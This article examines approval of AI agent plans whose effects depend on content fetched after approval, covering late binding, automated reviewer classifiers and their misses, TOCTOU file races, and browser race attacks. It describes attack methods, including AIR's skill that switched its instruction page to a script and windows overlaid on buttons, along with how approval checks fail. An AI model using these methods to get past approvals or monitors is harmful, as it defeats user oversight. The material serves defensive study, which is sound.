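# Approving an AI agent's plan when its effects depend on content fetched later

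## What an agent's plan is and what approving it means

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running programs, reading web pages or placing orders, as well as by writing text. Some of these actions cost money or are hard to undo, so many agents ask for approval before they act. This works well when the request contains everything that matters about the action, but often it doesn't. An agent may ask to run a script, buy a part at the current price or update a record without including the script, price or record in the request, and any of these can change before the agent acts. How much an advance approval can settle then depends on exactly what the agent proposed and what the approver agreed to.

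### Agents, tool calls and plans

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes agents as systems that pursue goals, which users often state in ordinary language, using tools such as memory, a computer interface and a web browser. Scaffolding is the code that connects the model to these tools and lets it work through many steps with little supervision. The model itself only produces text. It acts on the world when the scaffolding extracts part of that text and executes it.

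That piece of text is a tool call, which *Before the Tool Call* (2026) defines as "a structured request to execute a named function with specific parameters". The Model Context Protocol connects models to outside programs, and *Tools* (2026), part of its specification, gives an example. The model names a tool, `get_weather`, and supplies one argument, the location "New York". A server runs the function and returns the result, 72°F and partly cloudy.

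A person approving a tool call in advance can review the tool's name and arguments, but not the result, which doesn't exist until the call runs. The Model Context Protocol recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, and that the client program show the user a tool's inputs before it contacts the server. Approving a request for the weather in New York without knowing the forecast is harmless. But if the call downloads and runs a program, the inputs may consist of a single web address, which doesn't show the user what the program will do.

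A plan is the list of steps, possibly with branches, that an agent proposes before acting. Many agents never write one. They choose a call, read the result and choose the next call, so a reviewer can approve only one call at a time. Huang and Zhou (2026) describe the alternative, plan-and-execute, in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*. A planner splits the task into subtasks and decides which must wait for others, and one or more executors carry them out. Planning first takes longer. Subtasks that are too small waste effort on coordination, and executors struggle with ones that are too large.

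Consider an office agent that proposes this plan to a manager:

1. Download a supplier's installation script and run it.
2. Read the current price of a part.
3. Buy 40 units if the total is at most $600.
4. Mark the order as paid in the company database.

The plan has structure that no single tool call has, because it makes one step depend on the result of another. The agent will buy only if the price is $15 a unit or less. But the plan is also less exact than the calls that will carry it out. A tool call needs definite arguments, whereas the plan can refer to "the current price" before the agent has read it. Content that the agent reads later will supply the price, which is an example of what programmers call late binding.

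### Approval, permission and grant

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes approvals from permissions and task grants, though people often use "approval" and "permission" interchangeably. A permission is a unit of policy that allows a specific operation. A task grant gives an agent part of a user's authority under stated conditions. An approval is an explicit confirmation, from the user or a designated reviewer, that allows a sensitive operation or widens the task grant.

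In the office example, the agent's account may have permission to write to the order database whether or not anyone has asked for a part. The manager's request to restock the part is a grant, and the manager's "yes" to the four steps is an approval. None of these three implies the others, just as access to a document doesn't necessarily include authority to send it to someone. Here, an approval is a recorded decision, by a person or an automated reviewer, that a stated action or plan may run.

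### What current products ask people to approve

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 59 academic papers, 21 production agent systems and 26 security plugins, with data up to April 2026. They found runtime approval, in which the agent pauses for a human decision, in 15 of the 21 production systems. The table lists the kinds of things these designs show a user, with the office order as an example. Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI), Gemini CLI (Google) and Devin are mainly coding agents, while Manus is a general-purpose agent.

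| Object of the approval | Where Wang and colleagues found it | What the manager would decide in the office |
|---|---|---|
| One command or call | Claude Code, Manus, ChatGPT Actions | Whether this download command may run |
| A batch of related operations | IsolateGPT, a research system | Whether the price lookup and the purchase may run together |
| A plan | Devin; ACE, a research system | Whether all four steps may run |
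| A file change, with old and new lines side by side (a diff) | Claude Code, Devin | Whether these exact lines may go into a file |
| Wider permissions | Gemini CLI, Codex | Whether the agent may reach the supplier's site at all |

In production, agents mostly ask for approval of single commands and calls. Products also differ in how much one "yes" covers. Claude Code's prompts apply to the literal command, while LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, attaches its prompts to the tool. GitHub's Copilot CLI can let a user grant approval for a whole session at the start. Codex bases approval on location. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that, in the usual configuration, the agent edits files and runs commands inside its working directory without asking, but asks before editing files elsewhere or using the network.

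What the approver sees varies just as much. By default, ChatGPT Actions and Manus show little more than a prompt to allow the action, and Claude Code shows the raw command. Wang and colleagues point out that diffs and plans, the most informative displays, accompany the less common kinds of approval. A diff also shows the approver the exact text that will end up in the file, whereas a download command shows only where the text will come from.

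In the simplest arrangement, the user approves or rejects each action separately. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing with three levels of autonomy. At "assist", the agent only proposes changes and the user makes them. At "approve", it asks for confirmation before certain actions, and at "autopilot", it acts without confirmation. At the "approve" level, the agent can edit files inside the user's project directories without asking. It needs confirmation each time it submits a computing job or writes elsewhere in the home directory, because such a write could alter the agent's own permission settings.

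In Claude Code's plan mode, documented in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent reads files, runs exploratory commands and writes a plan. It ordinarily cannot edit the source code until the user accepts the plan, which the user can first change in a text editor. The user can approve the plan and review each edit by hand, approve it and be asked far fewer questions afterwards, or send the agent back to planning. Accepting the plan therefore both endorses its text and switches the session into a mode that determines how much the later steps are checked. Devin instead has one checkpoint for the plan and another for the finished code.

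A standing approval lets an agent take later actions of the same kind without asking again. A user creates one by clicking "always allow" or by writing a rule. According to Huang and Zhou, the system usually checks rules that forbid actions first, then rules that allow them, and refers any action that matches neither to a person. The rules tend to identify actions by some outward feature. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company's network policy, which uses the destination to let Codex contact expected sites, block others and require approval for unfamiliar domains. Other Codex rules match the opening words of a command, such as `cargo test`. Such rules are attractive because people accept 93% of Claude Code's prompts anyway, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

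### Automated reviewers

The approver can be a model instead of a person. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, judges most shell commands and web requests before they run. File reads and edits inside the project skip the classifier, as do actions that match the user's narrower standing rules. Wang and colleagues reported that Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, but terminal sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team subscriptions now normally start in auto mode.

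Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. On 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It let through 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. That 17% is only about nine cases, so the rate is a rough guide. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the classifier took this to cover a forced overwrite of the repository's history. An automated reviewer therefore still has to work out what the user approved from whatever the user happened to say.

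It also works from partial information. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls. This keeps hostile text on a web page from influencing it, but also means it often cannot check where a detail came from. If an agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found the identifier in a query or made it up. For a script fetched from the web, it would have the command and the address but not the script's text. By default, Anthropic has the classifier block commands that download and execute code, and this rule would apply to the first step of the office plan.

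OpenAI chose differently for Codex. Its *Auto-review* describes a reviewer agent that receives the exact request and a condensed transcript, including relevant tool outputs, and occasionally makes read-only checks of its own. It examines only actions that already need approval, such as those that would cross the sandbox boundary. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can proceed where policy allows, high-risk ones need sufficient authorisation from the user, and the reviewer refuses critical ones. A user can override a refusal, but only for that exact action and for one retry, which the reviewer still examines and can refuse again.

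Approval of an "exact action" is more precise when the request contains what the user cares about than when it only refers to it.

### Names, contents and hashes

A web address, a file path and a version tag (a label such as "v2.1" that a publisher attaches to a release) are all names that software uses to find content. The same name can lead to different content at different times. The owner of a website can replace the script at an address, any program with write access can overwrite the file at a path, and on many systems a publisher can move a tag to a different release.

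Tool calls often refer to data by an identifier. In another example from the Model Context Protocol, a shopping tool creates a basket and returns the identifier `bsk_a1b2c3`. Later calls pass that identifier back, and the server looks up the basket's contents each time. Someone who approved a payment for `bsk_a1b2c3` would have approved only the identifier, and the amount charged would depend on what the basket held when the payment went through.

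Some products already treat names with caution. In a code project, a remote is a named address for a copy of the repository. Claude Code's classifier trusts the remotes that a project had when the session started, but if a command points one of those names at a new address during the session, the name loses its trusted status. A web address can also give an agent different text depending on a setting in Codex, whose search tool returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains by default but lets users switch to live pages.

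Programmers can refer to content itself by its hash, or digest, which is a short fingerprint that a program computes from the content. SHA-256, a common method, turns any input, from one word to a whole film, into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one letter gives an unrelated one. For example, the fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

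There are more possible inputs than hashes, so some different inputs must share a hash. Finding any such pair by trial and error would take on the order of 2^128 attempts, so in practice one can treat a hash as belonging to only one input. Someone who records a script's hash can compute it again later to check whether even one character has changed. The hash identifies which script somebody meant, but it doesn't show whether the script is safe or where to find a copy.

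### What did the manager approve?

The manager reads the office agent's plan and approves it at 9:00. The plan runs at 9:20. Two numbers in it are exact, the 40 units and the $600. Most of the rest refers to things by name or description: a script at the supplier's address, the current price of a part, an order in a database. The manager may even have read every line of the script at 9:00, but the plan doesn't record the text the manager read.

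In twenty minutes, the supplier could publish a corrected script, an intruder on the supplier's website could substitute a harmful one, the price could rise, or a colleague could cancel the order in the database. None of these events would change the wording of the plan or the record of the manager's decision. The manager could have approved the plan's four sentences, the script as it stood at 9:00, whatever script the supplier's address returns at 9:20, or a result, namely 40 parts for no more than $600 and a database that correctly records the payment.

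## Late binding: what is settled after approval

To state exactly what the office plan leaves open, let c be an action as its approver reads it. Let s be the external state, meaning everything outside the action's text that affects what the action does. Let E(c, s) be the effect of carrying out c in state s, meaning the set of changes it makes in the world, such as files written, money moved and messages sent.

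The manager decides at check time, when the state is s₀, and the agent acts at use time, when the state is s₁. The manager therefore approves action c with the effect E(c, s₀) in mind, but the company gets E(c, s₁). An action is late-bound when E(c, s) differs between states that could hold at use time. For example, the same approved instruction, "Buy 40 units at the current price", costs the company $560 if the part sells for $14 and $600 if it sells for $15.

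Late binding depends only on what was approved, so a purchase can be late-bound even if nothing changes afterward. If the price stays at $14 all morning, the purchase is still late-bound, because the approval didn't fix the price. The effect can also be unexpected even if s₁ and s₀ are the same, because the manager sees only a small part of s₀.

Read literally, the definition covers almost every action, since even a command that adds one line to a file does nothing if the disk is full. In practice, the important questions are which part of the effect can vary, how much it can vary, and who can control it.

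### What an approval can leave open

The open part of an action can be its target, a value, code, the surrounding environment or instructions. The target is what the action changes. Suppose an agent has approval to delete the oldest backup. At 9:00 that is March's, but a scheduled clean-up removes it at 9:10, so the agent's command at 9:20 deletes April's instead.

A value is a number or piece of text that the action uses, such as the price in the office plan or the exchange rate in a payment abroad. Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud servers, marks some values in its plans as known only after it has carried out the plan. An action with a wrong value usually changes the intended thing by the wrong amount, rather than changing something else as it would with a wrong target.

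Code is open when the action runs a program that its text only names, like the supplier's installation script. The open code can also be several layers down, in something that the named program installs. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a January 2026 demonstration of this by the security firm SafeDep. A Python script can begin with a list of the packages (ready-made pieces of code) it needs, which a tool called `uv run` installs when the script runs. If the list doesn't specify a package's version, the tool installs the current one. An attacker can publish a harmless script, wait for reviewers to accept it and then release a malicious version of the package. The files that the reviewers read haven't changed, and the malicious code didn't exist at the time of the review.

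The surrounding environment is the set of settings and programs that a command doesn't mention but that affect how it runs. When an agent runs `cat notes.txt` to display a file, the shell searches a list of folders, the PATH, and runs the first program named `cat` that it finds. If someone has put another program named `cat` in a folder earlier on the list, that program runs instead, but the approval request looks the same.

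These kinds of openness need different remedies, because a company can set a maximum for a price but not for a script.

### Add-ons that fetch their own instructions

Instructions are open when an action has a model read a text and follow it. Because a language model interprets the instructions, they can be written in ordinary English and can cover anything the agent is able to do. Many agents accept add-ons called skills, which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts. A skill can send the agent to a web page for further instructions.

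Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, works this way. Agents join by installing a skill, often on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, quotes the skill's instruction to add an entry to the agent's list of periodic tasks: if at least four hours have passed since the last check, fetch `heartbeat.md` from Moltbook's site "and follow it". Willison worried that the site's owner might one day abuse this arrangement, or that an intruder might take over the site.

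Moltbook changed the file for ordinary reasons. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) compared 41 archived snapshots and found six changes to Moltbook's instructions in the 40 days from 27 January to 9 March. After Moltbook redesigned the heartbeat at the start of March, the number of posts a day halved. Agents ignored advice such as "upvote good posts" until Moltbook made it an explicit step in the checklist they fetched. The version quoted in the paper has the agent check every 30 minutes. Even at one check every four hours, an agent fetches the file 240 times in 40 days after a single decision to install the skill. The owner approved only an address whose contents Moltbook controlled. The automatic scan at ClawHub, a registry of skills, flags this one because future remote instructions could change what the agent does.

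An attacker can use the same design. The Hacker News (2026) reported an experiment by AIR, a security firm, which published a skill advertised as building web pages with Google's design tool Stitch. The skill instructed the agent to install a Stitch software kit by following the documentation at an address that AIR controlled. At first the address led to Google's real documentation. Every scanner that AIR tried passed the skill, since the scanners read only the files in the package. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script, which only sent AIR the user's email address. AIR said the skill reached about 26,000 agents, but nobody else has confirmed the number, and the firm was launching its own skill marketplace at the time.

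*Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) advises users to inspect any outside addresses in a skill before using it. AIR's page would have passed that inspection while it led to the real documentation. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* calls such a skill "a pointer rather than a specification". It also cites AIR's finding that 17,822 of 142,836 published skills, about one in eight, referred to outside sources of instructions that might change.

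### Problems that look similar

Prompt injection is the problem most similar to late binding. An attacker plants text in something the agent reads, and the model treats that text as an instruction. For example, an email that the agent is summarising might contain an instruction to forward the user's contacts. Unlike prompt injection, late binding needs neither an attacker nor a model that reads the fetched content. A price can rise without an attacker's involvement, and a downloaded script can run without the model ever seeing its contents.

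The two also differ in what the approver agreed to. Someone who approves a summary of an email has agreed only that the agent should read it, not follow its instructions, whereas someone who installs a skill that says to follow a setup page has agreed that the agent should follow the page, whatever it contains. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* classifies AIR's experiment as both injection and modification after installation. A model that ignored all instructions in fetched content would have resisted AIR's script, but it would also have been useless for legitimate skills of the same design.

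Late binding is a separate fault from a misleading description. If an approver could inspect and freeze the whole external state, late binding would disappear, because only one effect would be possible and the approver could work it out. A misleading description would still be a problem. If an agent labels a command that deletes a folder "tidy up temporary files", the approver is wrong about the command itself. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) mentions a proposal by Weng that addresses this. In coding agents, the agent itself describes the action in the approval dialog, so Weng would have separate software display the real action and tie the approval to the command that runs. This would not rule out late binding, because the effects of an accurately displayed command can still depend on content fetched later.

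The model's own randomness is another source of variation. Language models usually pick each word by a weighted random draw, so the same request can produce a different command on another try. This randomness affects which command the agent issues, while late binding affects what a given command does. Both apply when someone approves a plan written in ordinary language, because the model has not yet turned the plan into commands.

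Replanning also changes c. If the supplier's site is down and the agent decides to order elsewhere, it has a new plan that the manager hasn't approved. If the original plan already contained a branch for that case, the state would only determine which steps the agent took from among those the manager had read.

### Cheapest offers, test commands and cheques

An approval to "buy the cheapest offer" is late-bound because it leaves open both the seller and the price. The approver may have meant a rule, to buy whichever offer is cheapest at the time of purchase, and then nothing seems wrong if the agent buys from a different shop than the one that was cheapest at the time of approval. But the words could also mean the particular offer that was on the screen when the approver said yes, in which case buying from any other shop breaches the approval. (Philosophers call these the *de dicto* and *de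 re* readings.) Even someone who meant the rule probably had a normal range of offers in mind, which wouldn't include a fake listing that a fraudster has priced a cent below the rest.

Running a test command is a harder case, because its purpose is to run code that may change after approval. In JavaScript projects, `npm test` runs whatever command the project's configuration file lists under "test", and that command usually runs the project's own code. A programmer who lets an agent run it after each edit wants to test the new code, so limiting approval to the code that already existed would defeat the purpose. The programmer can still expect the tests to read the project's files and report failures, and not to send those files to a stranger. The approval therefore covers any code whose effects stay within those expectations.

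When an amount is late-bound, the person approving it either lets someone else choose it later or gives a rule that determines it. Someone who signs a blank cheque lets the holder write in any amount the account will cover. Someone who sets up a direct debit to pay off a credit card each month also leaves the amount open, but it has to equal the balance due, so they can check afterwards whether the bank paid the right sum.

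That difference shrinks if the payee keeps the records. A creditor who can add charges to the balance before the 30th has something close to a blank cheque, and so does anyone who controls the page where an agent looks up the price.

### Staying within the permitted effect

In all of these cases the effect may vary, as long as it stays inside some boundary. That boundary is the permitted effect, the set of changes that the approval allows. Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, a separate study from the survey by Wang, Li and Tian, writes it as Perm(c) and states the condition that an approved action should meet, here in the notation above:

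E(c, s) ⊆ Perm(c)

Every change that c makes in the state where it runs must belong to the permitted set. In the office plan, for example, that set includes payments of $560 and $600 but not $640. Wang applies this condition to the state at the moment the software runs the action. An approver who wants a guarantee in advance needs the condition to hold in every state that could occur at use time, because nobody yet knows which one will.

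The condition sets only an upper boundary. If the agent buys nothing, E(c, s) is empty and so lies within any permitted set, but the manager still has no parts. Whether the effects meet the condition also depends on how they are described. In an example from *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), a user approves payment of invoice 4711, and then the vendor is blocked. The same sum would still go to the same account, so the effect is what the user approved if it is described as a transfer of money, but not if it is described as a payment to a vendor in good standing. The paper's system ties each approval to the state of the task, so blocking the vendor cancels the approval.

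### An approved commit with an extra edit

Wang measured how an approved action in Claude Code can exceed its permitted effect, using a task with no attacker. In Git, the program that most developers use to record a project's history, a developer first stages the edits that should go into the next record and then runs `git commit` to save them. A project can also have hooks, small scripts that Git runs automatically at certain moments. The test project had a hook that staged every changed file just before each commit, a convention that Wang describes as common.

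The project contained a source file and a file of scratch notes with an unstaged edit. Claude Code's settings allowed the exact command `git commit -m "wip"`, in which "wip" is only the commit message. In 9 of 20 runs (45%), the commit included the edit to the scratch notes. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 26% to 66%.

Every commit that went through carried the scratch notes, so the 45% rate reflects the model's choice of command rather than an unreliable hook. In ten of the other runs, the agent tried a narrower commit, such as one limited to the source file. Claude Code refused it because it didn't match the approved text, even though the approved command had a wider effect. In the remaining run, the agent never tried to commit.

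Whether the extra edit was unapproved depends on what one takes the approval to cover. Wang's policy covers what the approved text names or directly produces. It excludes the edit, which got in only through a hook that the text doesn't mention. A developer who had installed the hook could reasonably object that in this project "commit" means "commit everything". Wang acknowledges setting the policy without asking real users what they thought they were approving. Nobody clicked "approve" during the runs, since the permission was already in the settings. The study covers one product with one model, in environments that Wang built, so the 45% is not an estimate of how often this happens to ordinary developers, which would depend largely on how many projects have such hooks.

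Wang also built a defence called Approval Token. A separate program computes a cryptographic code from seven recorded fields: the person who gave the approval, the agent, the session, the tool, its arguments, the scope of the permission and the expiry time. Before a call runs, the program recomputes the code from the call's details and blocks the call if no valid token matches. The code depends on a secret key, which is meant to keep the agent from forging a code.

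When Wang replayed the recorded calls through this check, it changed the outcome of only one of the 20 runs, and the extra edit still got through in eight. In the run it blocked, the agent had added `&& git status`, which displays the state of the project after the commit, to the approved command. Claude Code had allowed this harmless addition, but the token required an exact match, so the check blocked the run because of the addition and not because of the hook. In the eight runs where the edit got through, every recorded field matched what had been approved. Of the agent's six commands in one live trial, the check blocked the five that only inspected the project and allowed the commit that included the notes.

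The token failed because the program computes it from c and the details of the approval, but the hook is part of s. In a project without the hook, the same command would have the same recorded fields and a different effect. A check that uses only those fields must return the same result for both projects, even though the effect is in the permitted set in only one of them.

Comparing the state at approval with the state at execution wouldn't have caught the problem either, because the hook was in place before the settings granted the permission. That comparison helps with a race, where something changes between check and use. According to Wang, someone would have to examine the project's hooks and scripts before approval to work out what the command will do there. This requires either software that can analyse arbitrary scripts or a model that judges whether a side effect fits the approval,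 and Wang tested neither.

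## Races between check and use

A race involves a change, unlike the problem with the Git hook. Someone checks a fact, the fact stops being true, and an action that relies on it goes ahead anyway. Security engineers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use (TOCTOU) race. *Portably Solving File TOCTTOU Races with Hardness Amplification*, by Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues, reports that McPhee described it in 1974 as a fault in which the checked values change before the operation that depends on them.

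Engineers learned much of what they know about these races from programs that access files. Some of the fixes they tried in those programs failed, and agent designers have since turned to similar ones.

### How a program opens the wrong file

On Unix systems such as Linux and macOS, some programs run with the full rights of the administrator, called root, no matter who starts them. The program for changing passwords is one, because ordinary users can't write to the file that lists everyone's accounts. Such a program could open any file on the machine, so it has to avoid doing things for users that they couldn't do themselves.

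Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, give the example of xterm, a terminal program that can save a log of the user's session. Several versions had this flaw. They ran as root and made two requests to the operating system before writing the log. The first, `access`, checks whether the user who started the program may write to the named file. The second, `open`, opens the file for writing. Suppose the user asks xterm to save the log to `/tmp/X`, a file they own in a shared folder.

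| Step | The program, running as root | The attacker, an ordinary user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calls `access` on `/tmp/X`. The answer is yes, because the user may write to this file | |
| 2 | | Deletes `/tmp/X` and makes that name point to the system's password file |
| 3 | Calls `open` on `/tmp/X` and gets the password file | |
| 4 | Writes the log into the password file | |

Both calls worked correctly, and the answer in step 1 was true of the file that had the name at the time. A single call to the operating system is atomic, meaning no other program can interfere halfway through it, but on Unix another program can interfere between two consecutive calls.

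Programs that delete files can have the same problem. Many sites run a clean-up script as root to remove old files from `/tmp`. In an example from Tsafrir and colleagues, an attacker creates a folder called `/tmp/etc` and puts a file named `passwd` in it. The script checks that `/tmp/etc` is a real folder and not a link. The attacker then swaps the folder for a link to the system's `/etc`, and the script deletes the real password file.

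Bishop and Dilger call this a binding flaw, because the program assumes that a name stays bound to the same object. An attacker can exploit it only if the program leaves an interval between one operation and a second that depends on it, and someone untrusted can change what the name refers to during that interval. If only trusted users could write to the log file's folder, the interval would be harmless.

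The office plan meets both conditions, since the supplier's script can change in the twenty minutes after the manager approves it.

### Why checking again didn't help

An obvious repair is to check more than once. Dean and Hu (2004), in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, proved that no number of checks can be enough under three assumptions:

1. The program can find out whether the user has access only by asking about the file's name.
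2. No call both checks access and returns something permanently attached to the file.
3. The attacker can win every race, that is, can make a change between any two of the program's calls.

The proof describes an attack that works on any such program. The attacker chooses one file that the user may open and one that the user may not. The attacker points the name at the permitted file just before each check and switches it to the forbidden file just after. Every check therefore examines the permitted file, while every other call reaches the forbidden one. Comparing the results doesn't help, because every check returns the same result and the program opens the same file each time.

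Dean and Hu note that the argument extends beyond files to any case where a program cannot check a resource and acquire it in a single step, provided that the attacker controls the timing.

They then tested whether real attackers control the timing that well. On two computers, each with a single 500 MHz processor, their attack on the ordinary `access` and `open` sequence succeeded 15 times in 2.5 million attempts. On a machine with two processors, it succeeded in about 12% of a million attempts, because one processor could run the attack while the other ran the program.

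These figures suggested a defence that makes the attacker win many races in a row. After the usual check and opening, the program repeats both steps k times and confirms that it has opened the same file each time. The attacker now has to switch files between every pair of neighbouring calls, which takes 2k + 1 successful switches. If each one succeeds independently with probability p, the whole attack succeeds with probability of about

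p^(2k+1)

With k = 7, the attacker has to win 15 races. Even at p = 0.1, the chance of winning all of them is 10^-15. Dean and Hu thought this adequate for most purposes.

A year later, Borisov, Johnson and colleagues (2005) published a reply with the same main title, *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, in which they defeated the defence in 92 of 100 trials on FreeBSD, 98 on Linux and 100 on Solaris, all with k = 7. The formula still applied, but they raised p to nearly 1 by giving the program a file name that led through a maze of nested folders and links. On Linux, such a maze could make the system visit more than 80,000 folders to find one file. If any of them wasn't already in memory, the program had to wait for the disk, which gave the attacker plenty of time to make the switch.

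The attacker also had to know when each call began. Unix records when a program last followed a link, so the attacker put a link at the entrance to the maze and watched for its recorded time to change. The random delays that Dean and Hu had recommended between calls made no difference to an attacker who could see each call start. Even with k = 1,000, the attack succeeded in 83 of 100 trials on Linux.

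Hu later conceded that the attack had "beautifully and thoroughly demolished" the scheme. Tsafrir and colleagues designed another probabilistic defence, but Cai, Gui and Johnson (2009) broke it too and advised programmers to use provably secure methods. The 2004 estimate was based on how often one particular attack succeeded, so it was little help in predicting the success of an attacker who finds a way to slow the program down and watch it work.

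### Holding the file instead of its name

Avoiding the race requires making one of Dean and Hu's assumptions false. When a Unix program opens a file, the system gives it a file descriptor, a handle that stays attached to that file even if someone deletes or reuses its name. The system looks up a path name again on each call, so the same path can lead to a different file. Bishop and Dilger conclude that two calls through the same file descriptor cannot have a binding flaw, whereas two calls that use the same path may.

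A root program can therefore avoid a separate permission check on the file's name. Borisov and colleagues recommend that it start a helper process, which gives up root's rights, opens the file as the ordinary user and passes the handle back. The system checks the user's permissions as it opens the file, so there is no gap between check and use in which the file could be switched. This took 135 microseconds on their Linux machine, compared with 30 for the repeated checks with k = 7. Tsafrir and colleagues objected that giving up rights and passing handles work differently across versions of Unix, which makes it hard to write one implementation for all of them.

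A program can also open a handle to a folder and look up files from it, so later changes to the path leading to the folder don't affect those lookups (Linux man pages, *openat(2)*).

Programmers still write code with check-to-use races. Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, has been replacing its basic file commands with new versions in Rust, a language whose compiler rules out many memory errors but not races over file names. *uutils coreutils CVEs* (Funk, 2026) reports that an audit of the new commands found 113 issues, and that Ubuntu 26.04 kept the old programs for copying, moving and deleting files because of check-to-use races. According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-35362* (2026), the developers of the new commands had also enabled a handle-based protection only on Linux, which left macOS and FreeBSD exposed.

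A handle fixes which file the program has, but another program with permission to write to that file can still change its contents after the check. Bishop and Dilger therefore require that untrusted users be unable to alter either a file that a program reads or the file's name.

### The same race on a web page

A browser agent sends a language model a screenshot of a page or a structured list of its elements. Several seconds later the model returns an action, such as a click, and the agent carries it out, but the page may have changed in the meantime. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Atomicity for Agents* that an advertisement on the Forbes homepage can load over the spot the agent has already decided to click, and the agent, unlike a person, would not notice it and wait.

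They define the fault with a function Bind(a, s), the element or value that action a refers to when the page is in state s. With s_c for the state at check time and s_u for the state at use time, a vulnerability occurs when

s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

The second condition implies the first, because the same action can't refer to two different things unless the page has changed. But a page can change in many ways that leave the agent's button where it was.

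The adversary in the study controls a website that the agent visits and can change the site's content and timing. The adversary doesn't tamper with the agent or plant instructions for the model to follow. The study tested ten open-source agents on nine pages built for it and on five real websites.

| What changes | Pages built for the test | Real websites |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | A subscription pop-up covers a link; a carousel moves to another advert; a late advert takes an item's place | Rotating promotions on eBay and Amazon |
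| Data | A ticket price or an auction bid jumps from $500 to $700 when the limit is $600; a rising share price falls; an item sells out | Apple's share price; Bitcoin's price; a shared Google spreadsheet |
| Expiry | A one-time password lapses; a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors, times out | None |

Seven of the ten agents failed on all 14 change cases. The other three, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, withstood all five layout changes but failed on the remaining nine cases.

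These three agents choose a page element, such as the "Continue reading" button, rather than a position on the screen. If the page moves the button, the click follows it, and if the button disappears, the click usually fails instead of landing on something else. The method of clicking matters here, since another agent, Midscene, reads the page's structure but clicks on coordinates, and it failed every layout case.

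Choosing an element is a little like holding a file handle, in that it fixes what the agent clicks. It doesn't fix the price beside it, so an agent that decides to buy at $500 still presses the right button when the price has gone up to $700. The comparison is also somewhat generous, because agents often find elements by an identifier in the page's code. An identifier is a name, and a hostile site could move it to a different button. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a change of identifiers can affect agents of this kind too. Their layout cases mostly cover or move things, so the clean record of these three agents is better evidence that they can cope with an untidy page than with a malicious one.

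The results don't show how often agents go wrong in ordinary browsing, because the pages built for the test changed on a schedule designed to expose the fault. Some of the failures are also mild. On the Yahoo Finance page, an agent counted as failing if the share price it reported was out of date by the time it answered, which is hard to avoid when the price moves every few seconds. The expired password only loosely fits the definition, because the agent types the same code into the same box and the server no longer accepts it.

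Agents that operate a whole desktop leave a similar gap. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, timed an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 over ten tasks. The delay between the screenshot and the resulting action averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. In one attack, a hidden window appeared over a shop's "Place Order" button one second after the screenshot and received the click in all 45 trials. The same attack never worked on Qwen3.6-plus, but only because that model clicked slightly lower on the screen and missed the attacker's window. Xu's attacker can already run programs in the user's session, and so could do plenty of damage without the agent, but a website can change its own page without that access.

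### Checking again just before the click

Jiang and colleagues built a defence that monitors the page while the model is choosing an action. Modern browsers can notify a script when elements appear, disappear or change size, and when their text or certain attributes change. The monitor collects these notifications from when the agent observes the page. Immediately before acting, the agent checks whether there are any. If there are, it drops the action and alerts the user. Otherwise, the action goes ahead.

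The researchers added the defence to a sample agent published by OpenAI and ran each of the 14 cases ten times, counting a case as triggered if the agent went wrong in any run. All 14 cases triggered without the defence, and none did with it. The researchers also tried telling the model to be careful about page updates, which made no measurable difference; a warning can't help the model with a change that happens after it last checks the page.

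The defence added less than 0.05 seconds to each step. It didn't close the gap completely, because the final check and the click are still separate operations, about 0.13 seconds apart. Planning takes around ten seconds, so the gap shrank by a factor of about 77.

How much risk is left depends on whether an attacker can hit that short interval. In a simplified model, the agent's planning time is equally likely to be anything between a and b seconds, and the remaining gap lasts w seconds. If the gap is shorter than b − a, an attacker who schedules one change at the best possible moment succeeds with probability

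w / (b − a)

Jiang and colleagues estimated that planning took between 10 and 15 seconds, which gives an expected success rate of 0.13 / 5, or 2.6%. The attack succeeded less often in practice. A change scheduled for 13 seconds succeeded in 2 of 1,000 trials, and one made at a random time between 10 and 15 seconds succeeded in 3 of 1,000.

That is low for a single visit, but a site that received a thousand visits from such agents could expect to catch two or three of them. Bad timing also hurts the attacker here, which it didn't with files, because a change that comes too early stops the action and alerts the user.

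But the estimate shares a weakness with Dean and Hu's, because it assumes that the attacker can't tell when the final check happens. Jiang and colleagues argue that planning time varies with hardware and network delays that a website cannot observe. That is plausible, but they tested only fixed and random timing. They did not test an attacker who looks for signs of what the agent is doing, the way Borisov and colleagues used the recorded times of links.

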